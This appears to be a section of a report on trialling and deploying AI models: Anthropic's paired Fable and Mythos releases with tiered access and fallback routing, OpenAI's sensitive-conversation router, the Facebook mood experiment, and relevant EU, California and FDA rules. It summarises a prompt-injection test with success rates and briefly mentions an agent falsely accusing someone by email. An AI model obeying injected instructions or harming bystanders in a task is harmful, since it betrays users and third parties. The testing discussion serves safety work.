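| Vetted partners | Partners, and outsiders if someone misuses the model | Good for expert tasks, poor for ordinary use | Signed terms |

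None of these methods involves getting consent from bystanders. If an agent falsely accuses someone in an email, that person has not agreed to take part in the trial, even if the agent's user has.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now sells one model in two forms to different people. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

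Fable is available to developers and anyone with a paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications, when a safeguard flags a question about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Opus 5 answers flagged questions about biology. By default, Fable's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For much legitimate work, the safeguards seem to lower performance only slightly, since Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%.

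To get Mythos, people have to apply through a program for life scientists or one for security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems to find weaknesses. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must confirm that they run background checks.
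- Specialized Access covers authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and election interference. Unlike a volunteer's consent form, which mainly protects the volunteer, the vetting mainly protects people a misused model could harm.

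Fable and Mythos count as a more restricted and a less restricted variant, because a variant includes the safeguards around the weights. But they are not a baseline and a candidate, since neither is an older, trusted model and Anthropic did not wait for results from Mythos 5.2 before releasing Fable 5.2. We would also learn little about the safeguards by comparing their users, because Anthropic chooses Mythos's users partly for being unlikely to misuse it. The closest thing to a baseline here is the pair of Opus models that take over on risky subjects.

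The pairing has still worked somewhat like a gradual rollout, except that Anthropic has expanded what the model may do instead of its share of traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first pair, says the company deliberately made the safeguards strict. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. By September, Fable 5.1 let all its users search source code for security flaws.

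Handing risky questions to an older model can also create risks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one programming test, with the detectors for such attacks turned off, 57% of attempts succeeded. All the successes were among the roughly 64% of requests handed to the older Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. Turning on the detectors cut the overall success rate to 12.8%, the lowest of the four models tested. The attacker had practiced on the same scenarios, so these rates are probably much higher than real ones, but the gap between the two models is too large to dismiss.

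In a broader audit, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks also behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic points out that the help these older models can give is less dangerous. The fallback is therefore more conservative in limiting what a malicious user could learn, but less so in protecting an honest user from attacks. Fable 5.2 falls back to the same two models, so developers who use it for agents have reason to test the fallback too.

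Users can judge such a system only if they know when it has switched models. The first system card for Fable 5 announced another safeguard, which made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. According to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." A customer who got a poor answer could not have known whether the safeguard had caused it or the model was incapable of a better one. Anthropic later changed this safeguard to fall back to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do.

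### Routing sensitive conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI also switches models by subject, in this case to protect the person asking. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced on September 2 that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Reece (2025), a blogger who welcomed the plan but wished it had come earlier, quotes OpenAI as saying this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected."

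Later that month, some GPT-4o users reacted strongly to the answers they were getting. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing the router. He said that it worked on one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that the router now covered sensitive and emotional topics generally, although OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for acute distress.

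OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that by October, the company was sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, so that help came faster. The October update to the default model, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also makes the router's mistakes less dangerous.

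The case for routing is that a person in crisis should get the model best prepared to help, and may be unable to choose it. The objection is that OpenAI replaced a model adults had chosen and told them only if they asked. A small label on each answer would address much of this objection, though some people might resent being told that a program had classified them as distressed.

If a router removes sensitive conversations from both arms of an A/B test, the test can't measure how the candidate handles them. Removing them protects users during the trial, but the router will miss some of these conversations after the release, so the developer has to test the candidate on them separately, for example by replay. Comparing how many messages the router removes from each arm would also show whether the candidate draws people into more emotional conversations.

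### The dispute over unannounced experiments

The best-known dispute over testing on people without telling them concerns a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published it in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The change was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods.

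The researchers relied on Facebook's data use policy as consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment itself. *PNAS*, which published the study, later expressed concern that the study's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

Critics have a strong case. The experiment tested whether Facebook could change how people felt, and the participants, including any who were depressed, had no chance to refuse. Even with an average effect close to zero, a few people could have been seriously affected. A company that knows its users' weaknesses and can experiment on users in secret has power they cannot check. A chatbot company has at least as much of this power, since people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook.

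Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, has given the best-known defense of Facebook's experiment. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how its choices affected them. If it had changed the feed for everyone without measuring the effects, few people would have called that an experiment, even though more users would have been exposed and the company would have learned nothing. Meyer calls this inconsistency the A/B illusion. By this argument, releasing a model to all users without a trial is also an experiment on them, but a badly designed one because it has no control group.

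Researchers disagree about how often people object to a randomized comparison of two policies when they would accept either policy on its own. In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported this pattern among many of the 5,873 participants in 16 studies. But Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. If they are right, people mostly object to how the worse-off group is treated, and making the worst condition more acceptable would resolve many complaints.

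Meyer's argument is persuasive when the developer is willing to release either version and does not know which is better, because a small trial exposes fewer people than a full release. The argument does not justify giving people a version that the developer already believes is harmful. It also does not justify a trial that measures only engagement, since the developer would not learn about harm from it, or keeping a trial secret. Advance notice can change how people behave, but a developer can usually tell them afterwards and let them opt out of future trials.

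### What the law requires when a model changes

The law does not generally require a company to get permission before running an ordinary A/B test of a general chatbot. The rules most directly relevant to these tests depend on what the system is for or how powerful it is.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule on consent, but only for certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 60, as adopted in 2024, a company may test such a system on real people before putting it on the market if a national authority approves the test plan. The test may last six months and be extended once for another six, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent beforehand. They must know the purpose and length of the test, and they can leave at any time without penalty. Some police work is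 exempt from the consent requirement.

A substantial modification to a high-risk system already on the market requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

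A different part of the Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. If a signatory deliberately makes a change that materially affects a model's risks, such as further training or adding new tools, it must finish a new risk assessment before the changed model goes on the market.

The code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For instance, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests of dangerous ability, and have no known differences likely to raise the risk. A model with only a small change in tone might qualify. Mythos 5.2 would have difficulty qualifying on cyber risk, because Anthropic reports that it scored 76.3%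 on one cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act does not define a substantial modification, so developers must judge whether an update like the April 2025 change to GPT-4o would count.

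The California law also excludes access given to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate a model. This exclusion probably covers a partner hired to attack a candidate, but it is less clear whether it covers a canary release, in which users receive the candidate as part of their normal service. Employees are not outsiders, but the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

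The US Food and Drug Administration can approve future changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might retrain software that reads X-rays on images from a new scanner, and release the update only if it still finds at least 95% of fractures. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

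Of these rules, this one is the most like a well-run canary release, because the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. It suits a device with one defined task, whose manufacturer can define a good result in advance. A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for known harms, but not for an ability or habit that nobody expected the training to produce.
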